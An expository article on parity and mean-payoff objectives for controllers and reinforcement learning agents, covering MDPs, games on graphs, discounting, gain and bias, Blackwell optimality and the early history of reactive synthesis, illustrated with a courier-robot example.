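# Parity and mean-payoff objectives as specifications of long-run behaviour for controllers and learning agents

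## Background: agents that never stop, and how their behaviour is judged

Parity objectives and mean-payoff objectives are two standard ways of stating what a system that runs forever should do. A parity objective is a yes-or-no requirement on the events that keep recurring, for instance that a patrol robot keep returning to its charging point. A mean-payoff objective is to maximise the system's average reward per step over the long run. The mean payoff goes back to work on dynamic programming in the 1950s, and the parity condition goes back to work on automata and logic that began in the 1960s. Engineers use such objectives to compute controllers for hardware, software and robots. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards by trial and error, have also adopted both.

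### Why the verdict falls on an infinite run

Some tasks end, such as a game of tic-tac-toe or a trip through a maze. Learning algorithms use this by playing one episode, starting again from the beginning and combining the experience. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these episodic tasks with continuing ones, such as process control, in which the agent has a single uninterrupted lifetime. A bus arbiter, the circuit that decides which part of a computer may use a shared data line next, also has a continuing task. It cannot be given a final score because it has no last decision.

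Imposing an end, for example by scoring the arbiter after a million steps, changes the task. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that in tasks with a finite horizon, the best behaviour generally depends on how close the deadline is when few decisions remain. The arbiter could, for instance, skip a component that is due a turn at step 999,999 without penalty. The requirement "every component gets the line again and again" also has no truth value after a million steps, because the rest of the run can still make it true or false, whatever has happened so far.

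Adding up all the rewards is also a poor way to score a run that never ends. Suppose each useful step has reward 1. A machine that does something useful at every step and one that does so at every tenth step both accumulate an infinite total, so they get the same score. If rewards can be negative, the sum may not exist. With rewards 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) presents the usual ways of scoring an infinite run as ways around these problems. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) keeps the total as one of its four objectives, but only for rewards that are never negative. The total is then well defined, but different runs can still tie at infinity.

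### Models, runs and objectives

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent whose actions can have random outcomes. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over the next state. An agent that operates forever produces a run, an infinite sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions. A policy is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. A policy is positional if it always picks the same action in a given state, so a lookup table with one entry per state can store it.

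A policy and a starting state together assign probabilities to sets of runs. The probability of a finite history is the product of the probabilities of the choices and transitions along it, and a standard theorem of measure theory extends these values to sets of infinite runs in exactly one way. This gives meaning to phrases such as "the probability that the robot returns infinitely often".

A game on a graph replaces chance with an opponent. The agent and an adversarial environment move a token along the edges of a finite graph forever. The agent chooses the next edge at some vertices, and the environment chooses it at the others. In games, a rule that picks the next move from the history is called a strategy. One strategy for each player and a starting vertex determine a single run. Computer scientists care about this model because, as Chatterjee and Henzinger explain in *A Survey of Stochastic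 ω-Regular Games*, the vertices and edges represent the states and transitions of a system that reacts to its surroundings, and the two players represent the decisions that its designer controls and those that the designer does not. Building a correct controller then means finding a winning strategy. Some models combine an agent, an adversary and chance.

An objective is a way to judge runs. It can be either the set of good runs or a function that gives each run a number. A threshold turns such a function into a set. For example, "mean payoff at least 0.8" divides runs into good and bad, as a logical requirement does.

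A courier robot that starts in a field can illustrate the definitions. It earns 1 for each step it stays in the field. It can also drive to a depot, from which it can only drive back, and it earns 0 for each of these moves. The field also has a pit that the courier can drive into but never leave, and every step into or inside the pit earns 0. In this basic version, each action has only one possible outcome.

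### What parity and mean payoff have in common

Both objectives are defined using the liminf, or limit inferior, of a sequence. This is the largest number that the sequence eventually stays above, up to an arbitrarily small margin. Formally, it is the limit, as n grows, of the greatest lower bound of all terms from position n onward. This bound never decreases, because increasing n only removes terms. When a sequence takes only finitely many values, its liminf is the smallest value that occurs infinitely often. For example, the sequence 5, 0, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, … has liminf 2, and the 0 does not affect it because it occurs only once.

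For a parity objective, the designer assigns each state a priority, which is a non-negative integer. A run satisfies the objective if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often (the liminf of its priorities) is even, so smaller numbers override larger ones. Suppose that a repair has priority 0, a fault has priority 1 and normal operation has priority 2. If faults eventually stop, the smallest recurring priority is even and the run satisfies the objective. If faults go on forever, the run satisfies the objective only if repairs also go on forever, because the smallest recurring priority is then 0 instead of 1. These three priorities therefore express the requirement that if faults keep occurring, repairs must keep occurring. With only priorities 0 and 1, the requirement is to visit states with priority 0 infinitely often, which is called a Büchi objective.

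The literature often uses the opposite convention, in which the largest recurring priority decides whether a run satisfies the objective. Bertrand and colleagues use it, as do Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*. The two conventions are equivalent, because if d is the largest priority in the model, replacing each priority p by 2d − p reverses the order and keeps even numbers even.

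The mean payoff of a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is

liminf (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁) / n, as n goes to infinity.

Mean payoff is also called long-run average reward or gain. Its definition uses the liminf because on some runs the average never settles. The liminf is then the lowest level to which the average keeps returning. Bertrand and colleagues call this choice natural in formal verification because it emphasises the worst behaviour along a run.

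Parity takes the liminf of the priorities and mean payoff takes the liminf of the running averages of the rewards, and in both cases only the tail of the run matters. For parity, this is because no finite stretch affects which priorities occur infinitely often. For mean payoff, suppose all rewards lie between −R and R. Replacing the first m steps of a run with any other m steps changes the sum of the first n rewards by at most 2mR, so it changes their average by at most 2mR/n, which tends to zero as n grows. An objective is prefix-independent if such a replacement never changes whether a run satisfies it. "The courier visits the depot infinitely often" is prefix-independent, but "the courier is at the depot at step 5" is not.

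Averaging changes how much an infrequent event counts. An event that happens at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on recurs forever, so it counts in full for parity, but its contribution to the mean payoff tends to zero.

### The discounted sum, for contrast

Most of reinforcement learning scores a run in a third way. The discounted sum multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

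r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With rewards between −R and R, the discounted sum always converges, and its size never exceeds R/(1 − γ). However, early steps count most. With γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps carry about nine tenths of the total weight of an infinite run. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* rightly treats the discount factor as part of the objective, because changing γ changes the task.

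*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives a small planning problem in which minimising discounted cost can keep an agent from its long-run goal. The agent moves one position left or right at each step on a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and is supposed to reach position 5. Whenever the discount factor γ makes 1/(1 − γ) smaller than 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴, an optimal policy cycles forever and never reaches the goal, although the goal is reachable. This happens at γ = 0.9, which many practitioners would consider an ordinary discount factor, because the two sides are then 10 and about 11.4. It no longer happens at γ = 0.95.

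The courier shows the same effect. If the depot has priority 0 and the field and pit both have priority 1, the parity objective holds exactly on the runs that visit the depot infinitely often. The table shows the scores of five runs, all of which start in the field.

| Run of the courier | Priorities that recur | Parity | Mean payoff | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the field forever | 1 | violated | 1 | 10 |
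| Goes to the depot once, returns, then stays in the field forever | 1 | violated | 1 | 8.1 |
| Shuttles between field and depot without ever staying | 0 and 1 | satisfied | 0 | 0 |
| Stays 8 steps, goes to the depot, returns, and repeats this forever | 0 and 1 | satisfied | 0.8 | 8.7 |
| Stays 22 steps, then drives into the pit | 1 | violated | 0 | 9.0 |

Parity and mean payoff can rank behaviours in opposite orders. A courier that never leaves the field earns the highest possible average but violates the parity requirement, while one that only shuttles to the depot and back satisfies it but earns nothing. The courier can also repeat a tour of k steps in the field followed by a trip to the depot and back. Each tour takes k + 2 steps and earns k, so the mean payoff is k/(k + 2), which is 0.8 for k = 8 and 0.98 for k = 98. Repeating any such tour satisfies parity, and the mean payoff always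 rises with k.

The last two rows show that the discounted sum can rank the couriers wrongly when γ is too low. At γ = 0.9, a courier that works for 22 steps and then drives into the pit scores higher than one that does eight useful steps out of every ten forever. At γ = 0.99, the second courier scores higher, about 81 against 20. Raising the discount factor can correct this ranking, but Kazemi and colleagues point out that learning algorithms become slow and unstable as γ approaches 1, and that how close γ must be to 1 depends on the dynamics of the environment, which the learner does not know.

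### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

Well before parity objectives were common, programmers sorted requirements on endless computations into two kinds. A safety requirement says that something bad never happens, and a liveness requirement says that something good eventually does. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave a formal definition of liveness alongside one of safety, treating a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which every continuation also violates it. For example, the requirement that two processes never occupy a section of code that only one may enter is a safety property, because any violation happens at an identifiable moment. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies it. For example, the requirement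 that a waiting process make progress infinitely often is a liveness property, because progress remains possible however long the process has waited.

Alpern and Schneider stress that a violation of safety occurs at a definite point, while the good thing a liveness property requires can consist of infinitely many separate events, as progress does in the last example. A monitor watching a system from outside can therefore raise an alarm when a safety property fails, but it can never determine from a finite observation alone that a liveness property has failed.

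Their main theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove it, let P be any property, and let S be the set of sequences whose every finite beginning can still lead into P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P and all sequences outside S, so that the intersection of S and L is P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can lead into it. If a beginning can lead into P, it can lead into L, and if it cannot, all its continuations lie outside S and hence in L. For example, the requirement "stay in the field until you reach the depot" splits into the safety property "go nowhere else before the depot" and the liveness property "reach the depot eventually".

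When every sequence of states is allowed, any prefix-independent objective that at least one run satisfies is a liveness property, because one can continue any finite beginning with the tail of a satisfying run. This applies to both parity objectives and "mean payoff at least 0.8". On the courier's map, however, a run that has entered the pit has no continuation that satisfies "visit the depot infinitely often", so this objective also includes a safety requirement to stay out of the pit. The designer does not have to write that requirement down, because it follows from the objective and the map together.

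Engineers commonly use linear temporal logic (LTL) to state requirements precisely. Its formulas combine basic facts such as "the robot is at the depot" using "and", "or", "not" and the temporal operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". "Always eventually depot" is the courier's parity objective, since at every moment a further visit must lie ahead. "Always not pit" is a safety requirement. "Always, if a request comes in, then eventually a grant" is the requirement for the bus arbiter. It is a liveness property, but Alpern and Schneider use requirements of this form to show that liveness does not imply prefix-independence. A run without any request or grant satisfies the formula, but adding a single request at the start makes the run violate it.

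The ω-regular requirements are a broader class that contains all of LTL. A set of runs is ω-regular if a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences can recognise it. The automaton may accept a sequence if, for example, it passes through certain marked transitions infinitely often. "The robot is at the depot at every even-numbered step" is ω-regular because an automaton with two states can keep track of odd and even steps, but no LTL formula over the single fact "the robot is at the depot" expresses it. Asadi and colleagues call parity a canonical way of representing ω-regular requirements. Much of the theory concerns parity alone because an automaton with priorities can represent any requirement in the class.

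### Four ways to meet an objective

So far each verdict has concerned one run. When chance plays a part, a policy can produce many runs, so we must specify how to combine the verdicts on them.

A policy or strategy is surely winning if it meets the strictest demand, that every possible run satisfy the objective. Suppose snow blocks the courier's road, so that each attempt to reach the depot succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the robot in the field with nothing earned. Whatever the courier does, every attempt fails on some possible run, so it cannot surely satisfy the parity objective. Yet the probability of failing n times in succession is 1/2 to the power n, which tends to zero. A courier that keeps trying, and sets out again after each return, therefore visits the depot infinitely often with probability 1. Satisfying the objective with probability 1 is a weaker demand, called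 almost-sure winning. Bertrand and colleagues use a similar two-state example to separate the two notions.

If an opponent controls the snow instead, the opponent keeps the road closed forever and the courier loses. A designer's choice to model an uncertainty as chance or as an adversary can therefore change the result, and the objective does not settle that choice. Chatterjee and Henzinger note that sure and almost-sure winning coincide in games without chance where the players move in turn.

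For many purposes, it is sensible to require success with probability 1. Asadi and colleagues mention schedulers that make random choices, where the question is whether every thread of a program makes progress with probability 1. They add that a lower threshold is hard to justify when the model is a simplification. There is little reason to choose 0.99, for example, if nobody trusts the transition probabilities to two digits. Requiring probability 1 also removes the need for exact probabilities when deciding whether a policy in an MDP can reach a given state. The answer depends only on which transitions are possible, and the method that Bertrand and colleagues give for finding it never uses the exact probabilities. The answer for the courier would therefore be the same even if snow blocked the road 99 times out of 100.

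A designer can also combine the two demands. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) studies games in which one parity condition must hold on every possible run and another with probability 1. For the courier, the first condition might be to stay out of the pit and the second to keep visiting the depot.

Sometimes no policy can win even with probability 1. Suppose the courier starts on the wrong side of a bridge, away from field and depot, and one crossing in ten ends in the pit. No policy can then satisfy the parity objective with a probability above 0.9, so the natural aim is to reach 0.9. In general, the value of an objective is the highest probability that policies can attain or approach, against the worst opponent if there is one. Chatterjee and Henzinger call a player's ability to win with probability arbitrarily close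 to 1 limit-sure winning. When both players choose their moves at the same moment, a player may have this ability without any single strategy that wins with probability 1. Limit-sure winning coincides with almost-sure winning in stochastic games where the players move in turn, and Asadi and colleagues prove the same for parity objectives in robust MDPs, where an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a given set.

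The usual criterion for objectives that assign numbers is the expectation. If the courier crosses the bridge and then makes eight-step tours, its expected mean payoff is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because nine in ten runs earn 0.8 and the rest earn nothing. A courier with a guaranteed average of 0.72 on the safe side would have the same expectation and no risk. Because expectation doesn't reflect this difference, Latha and colleagues also treat other criteria, including the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For the worst tenth, it is 0 for the courier that crosses the bridge and 0.72 for the one on the safe side. Expectation also covers parity objectives. If a run scores 1 when it satisfies the objective and 0 when it doesn't, the expected score is the probability of satisfying the objective.

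Definitions of the mean payoff differ in the order of averaging. Latha and colleagues compute the long-run average of each run and then take the expectation over runs. Kazemi and colleagues take the expected total over the first n steps, divide by n and then apply the liminf. For a given policy, the first value can be lower than the second if the average fails to converge on some runs. Bertrand and colleagues show that in a finite MDP the best attainable value is the same under both definitions, and that a policy that is optimal under one is optimal under the other.

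## 1957 to 1979: the long-run average as an objective

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 and scored them by the discounted sum. In these games, two opponents choose actions, and chance helps to pick the next state. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) traces the mean-payoff version to Dean Gillette, who studied it in 1957. When the players move in turn, each has a positional strategy that is optimal for the average. Gillette's proof of this contained an error, which Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman corrected in 1969.

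Three other works supplied much of the theory. Ronald Howard's 1960 book on dynamic programming gave a method for finding a policy with the best long-run average in an MDP. In 1962 David Blackwell showed how such policies relate to those that are best under discounting. In 1979 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski studied games without chance on finite graphs. Liggett and Lippman's theorem already covered these games, but Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski explained the result in terms of cycles in the graph.

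### Runs whose average never settles

The courier robot can produce a run that has no average in the ordinary sense. It stays in the field for 1 step, shuttles to the depot and back for 2 steps, stays for 4, shuttles for 8, and keeps doubling the length of each block. Its rewards are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. After k pairs of blocks, the run has 4ᵏ − 1 steps, and exactly a third of them earned 1. The next block adds 4ᵏ steps that all earn 1, which raises the average to 5/7 for k = 1, to 21/31 for k = 2, and closer to 2/3 as k grows. The following block of 0s brings it back to 1/3, so the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

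Dorfman and Zwick (2026) point out in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that a plain limit therefore cannot serve as the definition. This run's average has a liminf of 1/3 and a limsup of 2/3. The limsup is the smallest number that the average eventually stays below, up to an arbitrarily small margin.

The liminf is the cautious choice for rewards. If it is at least 0.6, the average stays above 0.59 from some point on. If only the limsup is at least 0.6, the average keeps rising above 0.59, but the stretches it spends below that level can grow longer and longer. For costs, which the agent wants to keep low, the cautious choice is the limsup.

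The choice of definition does not change the value of a positional policy. On a map without chance, such a policy eventually repeats a cycle, and the average converges to the mean reward on that cycle. In an MDP, the average converges with probability 1. The courier needs unbounded memory to produce the oscillating run, because it has to count ever longer blocks. Since some positional policy is optimal under either definition, the best attainable value is also the same. Dorfman and Zwick write that the choice "makes essentially no difference" in mean-payoff games, and Latha and colleagues obtain the same complexity results for both versions.

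The choice between limsup and liminf matters when a single run has to achieve two averages. Suppose the designer wants the courier to spend a large share of its time in the field and a large share on the road. If the courier alternates between the two in blocks, each far longer than everything before it, both shares have limsup 1 and liminf 0. Under the liminf, the two shares can never add up to more than 1, as a designer would expect.

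### Gain and bias

After n steps, the expected total reward of a positional policy that starts in state s is roughly n·g(s) + h(s). The slope g(s) is the gain, which is the long-run average. The constant h(s) is the bias, the head start or handicap that comes from starting in s. (If the total keeps oscillating around a straight line, the bias is the average height of that line.)

The optimality equations determine the best gain. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, and let E denote the expectation over the next state s′. Then

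g(s) = max over a of E[g(s′)],

h(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) − g(s) + E[h(s′)] ),

where the second maximum covers only the actions that attain the first. The agent should first avoid moving anywhere with a lower gain. Among the remaining actions, it should prefer the one with the best immediate reward plus future head start.

A courier that stays in the field has gain 1 and bias 0 there. At the depot its gain is also 1, but its bias is 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, because it forgoes one step's earnings on the drive back. The pit has gain 0 and bias 0. The equations give the following comparison of the three actions in the field.

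| Action in the field | Gain of the next state | Reward − gain + bias of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| Drive to the depot | 1 | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 |
| Drive into the pit | 0 | excluded by its lower gain |

Staying is best, and the −2 is the loss from one trip to the depot, which takes two steps without earnings. The first equation matters more when chance is involved. If the courier starts across the bridge from the field, nine crossings in ten reach the field and the rest end in the pit, so crossing has gain 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the courier could safely earn an average of 0.72 by staying on its starting side, the first equation alone would be enough to show that crossing is better.

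The equations also explain why a positional policy is optimal in a finite MDP. Suppose first that every state has the same gain g. By the second equation, every action satisfies

r(s, a) ≤ g + h(s) − E[h(s′)].

Summing this inequality over n steps cancels all the biases except the first and the last, so the expected total is at most n·g plus a constant, and the expected average is at most g plus a constant divided by n. This bound holds for every policy, including those that depend on the full history. A policy that always picks a maximising action turns the inequality into an equality, so it attains g using only the current state. If the gains differ between states, adding a large enough multiple of g(s) to h(s) makes the inequality hold for every action, with g(s) in place of g. The same summation then gives the bound, because the expected gain never rises along a run.

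This argument assumes that the equations have a solution, and Howard's policy iteration finds one. It computes the gain and bias of the current policy, switches each state to a better action according to the equations, where one exists, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Suppose the courier begins by shuttling between field and depot. All gains and biases are then 0, and staying in the field scores 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the courier switches to staying. No action improves on this policy in the next round, so the method stops. It always stops, because there are finitely many positional policies and it never returns to one it has left.

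Policy iteration may take very long, however. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, construct deterministic average-reward problems, with at most four actions per state, on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. Earlier constructions of this kind for average reward needed random transitions. In their related construction for discounted reward, successive policies correspond to increasing binary numbers. They also show that changing only the state with the largest improvement in each round takes a polynomial number of rounds on deterministic problems. The exponential growth therefore comes from changing all the states at once, not from the average-reward objective.

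### The average as the limit of discounting

Blackwell approached the average differently, treating the undiscounted problem as the limiting case in which the discount factor γ approaches 1. In his summary of the 1962 paper *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, which Celebratio Mathematica reprints, he credited Howard with solving the discounted problem and called the undiscounted one "substantially more difficult".

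Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ makes the two objectives comparable. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the rewards. As γ rises, the weight spreads over more steps. For the courier that repeatedly stays eight steps and then visits the depot, the weighted average is 0.874 at γ = 0.9, 0.808 at γ = 0.99 and 0.801 at γ = 0.999, and it tends to the gain of 0.8. In general, the discounted value of a positional policy is

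g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + terms that vanish as γ tends to 1.

A courier that starts at the depot, drives back to the field and stays there has discounted value γ/(1 − γ), which is exactly 1/(1 − γ) − 1. The coefficient of 1/(1 − γ) is its gain, 1, and the constant term is its bias, −1.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximises the discounted sum for every γ above some threshold below 1. Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a positional Blackwell optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. For a fixed positional policy, the discounted values solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients involve γ, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values at a given state is also such a ratio, so it is zero either everywhere or at only finitely many discount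 factors. Since there are finitely many policies and states, the ranking of the policies stops changing above some γ below 1, and a policy that is best there remains best for all larger γ below 1.

A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best gain. Among positional policies, this follows from multiplying the discounted values by 1 − γ and letting γ tend to 1. For policies with memory, the proof also uses the fact that the liminf of the running average never exceeds the liminf of the weighted average as γ tends to 1. This gives a second proof that the agent needs no memory.

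*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes as a further consequence that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many intervals, each with one positional policy that is optimal throughout. Grand-Clément and Petrik show how to build an MDP with just two policies that alternate as the optimal one, over any number of intervals with any chosen boundaries. A designer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.95 and gets the same policy therefore cannot conclude that it has the best long-run average.

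### What the average ignores

Because the mean payoff is prefix-independent, no finite loss lowers the gain. A courier that shuttles uselessly for its first million steps and then stays in the field forever has gain 1, the same as one that stays there from the start.

Two positional policies can also tie on gain when one is plainly better. Suppose a second field also gives a reward of 1 per step, and driving there from the first field gives a single reward of 5. A courier that stays in the first field has gain 1 and bias 0. One that moves to the second field and stays there also has gain 1, but its bias is 5 − 1 = 4, so its total reward is 4 higher at every later time.

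A policy is bias optimal if, among the policies tied for the best gain, it has the largest bias in every state. Solving the two optimality equations doesn't guarantee a bias-optimal policy. In the example, the equations hold for any bias of the first field that exceeds the bias of the second by at least 4. If the excess is 10, staying is the only maximising action, and the courier forgoes the bonus although its gain is still optimal. Finding a bias-optimal policy requires a third equation of the same kind.

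Bias also misses some differences in discounted value. A reward of 1 now followed by −1 at the next step has the same gain and bias as a reward of 0 at both steps, but its discounted value is higher by 1 − γ. Arthur Veinott's 1969 work extends the comparison to further terms in the expansion of the discounted value. It ranks policies by gain, then by bias, then by the coefficient of each following power, using each coefficient only to break ties in the earlier ones. In an MDP with n ≥ 2 states, the coefficients up to the power n − 2 are enough to ensure Blackwell optimality. Gaubert and colleagues show that far fewer can suffice when transitions are deterministic and the rewards are small integers. For deterministic games, *A Nested Family of k-total Effective Rewards for Positional Games* (2014) defines another sequence of objectives, which begins with the mean payoff and the total reward.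 Both players have optimal positional strategies for each objective.

All these refinements still rank policies by gain first. A policy that loses a billion at the start and then averages 1.001 per step therefore ranks above one that averages 1 from the beginning, although it needs a trillion steps to catch up. A designer who cares what happens during those steps has to specify that separately or use a discount factor.

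### How close to 1 is close enough

Blackwell's theorem suggests a simple way to find a policy with the best average by solving the discounted problem with γ very close to 1. This requires knowing how close γ must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. They stress that this can be higher than the point above which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy remains discount-optimal.

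Their example has a single decision with three options. The first pays 1 immediately. The second pays 0, then 6, then −8, and the third pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. All later rewards are 0. The discounted values are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first option is optimal whenever γ > 1/2, but at γ = 3/4 the third also has value 1. An algorithm run at 3/4 may therefore return the third option, although it is worse than the first at every other discount factor. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4.

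They also bounded this factor for every finite MDP with rational data, as Andersson and Miltersen had done in 2009 for the wider class of turn-based games with chance. Each crossing point of two policies is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients that also has 1 as a root, and number theory limits how close together two different roots of such a polynomial can lie. The resulting bound is safe but extremely pessimistic. For the courier's three states, their formula requires γ to be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to 1, even though staying in the field is optimal at every discount factor.

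Later work has brought the bound down a long way. For the courier, the formula of Gaubert and colleagues gives 1 − 1/480, or about 0.998. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, lower this to 0.96. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. They also correct some of the 2025 bounds, which relied on a theorem about algebraic numbers without one of its necessary conditions. Their general result is that γ suffices whenever

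γ/(1 − γ) > 4·W·Mⁿ⁻¹·C,

where n is the number of states, the rewards are integers between −W and W, M is a common denominator of the transition probabilities, and C is the largest binomial coefficient in row n + 1 of Pascal's triangle.

One of their examples shows that the exponential factor Mⁿ⁻¹ is unavoidable. In a version with seven states, an agent can stay at home and earn 0 forever, or pay 1 for a lottery ticket. The ticket must win six draws in a row, each with probability 1/10, and any loss sends the agent home. An agent that wins all six earns 1 per step from then on. An agent that keeps buying tickets eventually wins with probability 1, so its gain is 1. But when γ is below about 0.999999, the optimal discounted policy is to stay at home, which has gain 0. Each extra draw brings the required discount factor ten times closer to 1.

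Without chance, the requirement on γ is much weaker if only the gain matters. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 that it is enough for 1/(1 − γ) to exceed 8Wn³. Full Blackwell optimality can still require discount factors much closer to 1. For a fixed W, Allamigeon and colleagues give examples without chance in which the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ) must grow at least like the cube root of n log n, while the best known upper bound grows like √n log n.

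These numbers matter in practice because the running time of common methods for discounted problems grows with 1/(1 − γ). Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming avoids this for MDPs. Its running time depends on the number of digits in γ, so it remains polynomial even with their very high discount factor.

Designers sometimes use only the fact that a threshold exists. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each problem given to a reasoning model as a finite-horizon MDP. Each MDP has a Blackwell discount factor below 1, and the largest of these is a threshold for any finite collection of problems. With a discount factor above this threshold, policies that are optimal with discounting are also optimal without it on every problem in the collection. The designer still doesn't know which discount factor to use, and adding a harder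 problem can raise the threshold.

### The average against an opponent

A mean-payoff game is played on a graph where each edge has a reward. One player, Max, wants a high mean payoff, and the other, Min, wants a low one. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Mean-Payoff Games*, Doyen interprets the rewards as changes in a battery's charge, so the mean payoff is the average change per step.

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, in *Positional Strategies for Mean Payoff Games*, paired this infinite game with a second game that ends when the token returns to a vertex it has already visited. The moves since the first visit to that vertex form a cycle, and the outcome is the cycle's mean reward. On the courier's map, staying in the field closes a cycle with mean 1 at once, and a trip to the depot and back closes one with mean 0. Since the second game is finite, working backwards from its possible endings gives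 a value v such that Max can guarantee an outcome of at least v and Min can guarantee one of at most v.

The infinite game has the same value, v. Max can follow the optimal strategy for the finite game while keeping a record of the path. Whenever a cycle closes, Max deletes it from the record and continues from the path that remains. Every deleted cycle has mean at least v, and the remaining path never visits a vertex twice, so it has fewer moves than the graph has vertices. Over a long run almost every move therefore belongs to a deleted cycle, so the mean payoff is at least v. Min can hold it to at most v in the same way.

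This strategy uses memory, so showing that positional strategies suffice takes a further argument, such as one based on discounting. For each γ below 1, both players have optimal positional strategies in the discounted game. As in Blackwell's proof, the values are ratios of polynomials in γ and there are finitely many pairs of positional strategies, so one pair is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Multiplying the discounted values by 1 − γ and letting γ tend to 1 shows that neither player can improve the mean payoff by switching to another positional strategy. Switching to a strategy with memory doesn't help either, because once one player's positional strategy is fixed, the other faces a one-player problem, which has an optimal positional policy.

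Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov (2004), in *Memoryless determinacy of parity and mean payoff games*, give a simpler proof by induction for finite games that stop when a vertex repeats. The proof also covers parity games. Ohlmann (2023), in *Positionality of mean-payoff games on infinite graphs*, lists several other proofs and notes that all of them need a finite graph. A single-player example shows what can go wrong on an infinite graph. Suppose that in each state k = 1, 2, 3, ..., the agent can stay and earn 1 − 1/k or move to state k + 1 and earn 0. A positional policy either moves forever and averages 0, or stops at some k and averages 1 − 1/k. An agent that stays k steps in each state k before moving on has a mean payoff of 1, which no positional policy reaches.

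On finite graphs, the equations for gain and bias carry over to games, with a minimum instead of a maximum at Min's vertices. In a discounted game, optimal strategies are easy to find from the vertex values, but Dorfman and Zwick prove that in a mean-payoff game, finding them from the gains alone is as hard as solving the game without knowing the gains, up to polynomial factors. If the players also know biases that solve the equations, each can pick an edge that attains the maximum or minimum.

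## 1962 to 2012: from logical requirements to parity conditions

### Church's question

In 1957, the year of Gillette's work on the mean payoff, the logician Alonzo Church asked whether a circuit can be built automatically from its specification. *Church's Problem and a Tour through Automata Theory* (Thomas, 2008) quotes the task as finding equations for "a circuit that satisfies the given requirement", or determining that no such circuit exists. The circuit runs forever, and at every step it receives an input and must immediately produce an output. Computer scientists now call this problem reactive synthesis.

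The circuit's output cannot depend on future inputs. Suppose each output has to be 1 exactly when the next input is 1. Every input sequence has a matching output sequence, yet no circuit satisfies the specification, because the next input has not arrived when the circuit must produce its output. The circuit also has only finitely many states. Thomas gives the example of outputting every input bit twice, so that 0, 1, … becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, …. This doesn't depend on future inputs, but the output falls further and further behind the input, so the circuit would have to store an ever longer stretch of input.

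Three results from the 1960s answered Church's question for specifications in monadic second-order logic, a language that can refer to points in time and to sets of them. In 1962 Julius Richard Büchi showed how to translate every formula of this logic into a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences. A Büchi automaton accepts a sequence if it can pass through marked states infinitely often while reading it. The automaton can be nondeterministic, so the same input may allow several next states, and a sequence needs only one successful run. For the requirement "requests eventually stop", the automaton starts in an unmarked state and may move to a marked state at any step. It can stay there only as long as no request arrives, so a successful run makes this move after the last request.

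A game needs a deterministic automaton, one that does not guess, because the players' moves alone must settle who wins. However, no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises "requests eventually stop". Such an automaton would have to accept whenever a finite history is followed by endless silence, so it would always reach a marked state after finitely many silent steps. One could then insert a request, wait for the next marked state, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept the resulting sequence although it contains infinitely many requests. In 1966 Robert McNaughton showed that deterministic automata suffice if they use a richer acceptance condition, which David Muller had introduced. A Muller condition is a list of sets of states, and the automaton accepts if the set of states it visits infinitely often is on the list.

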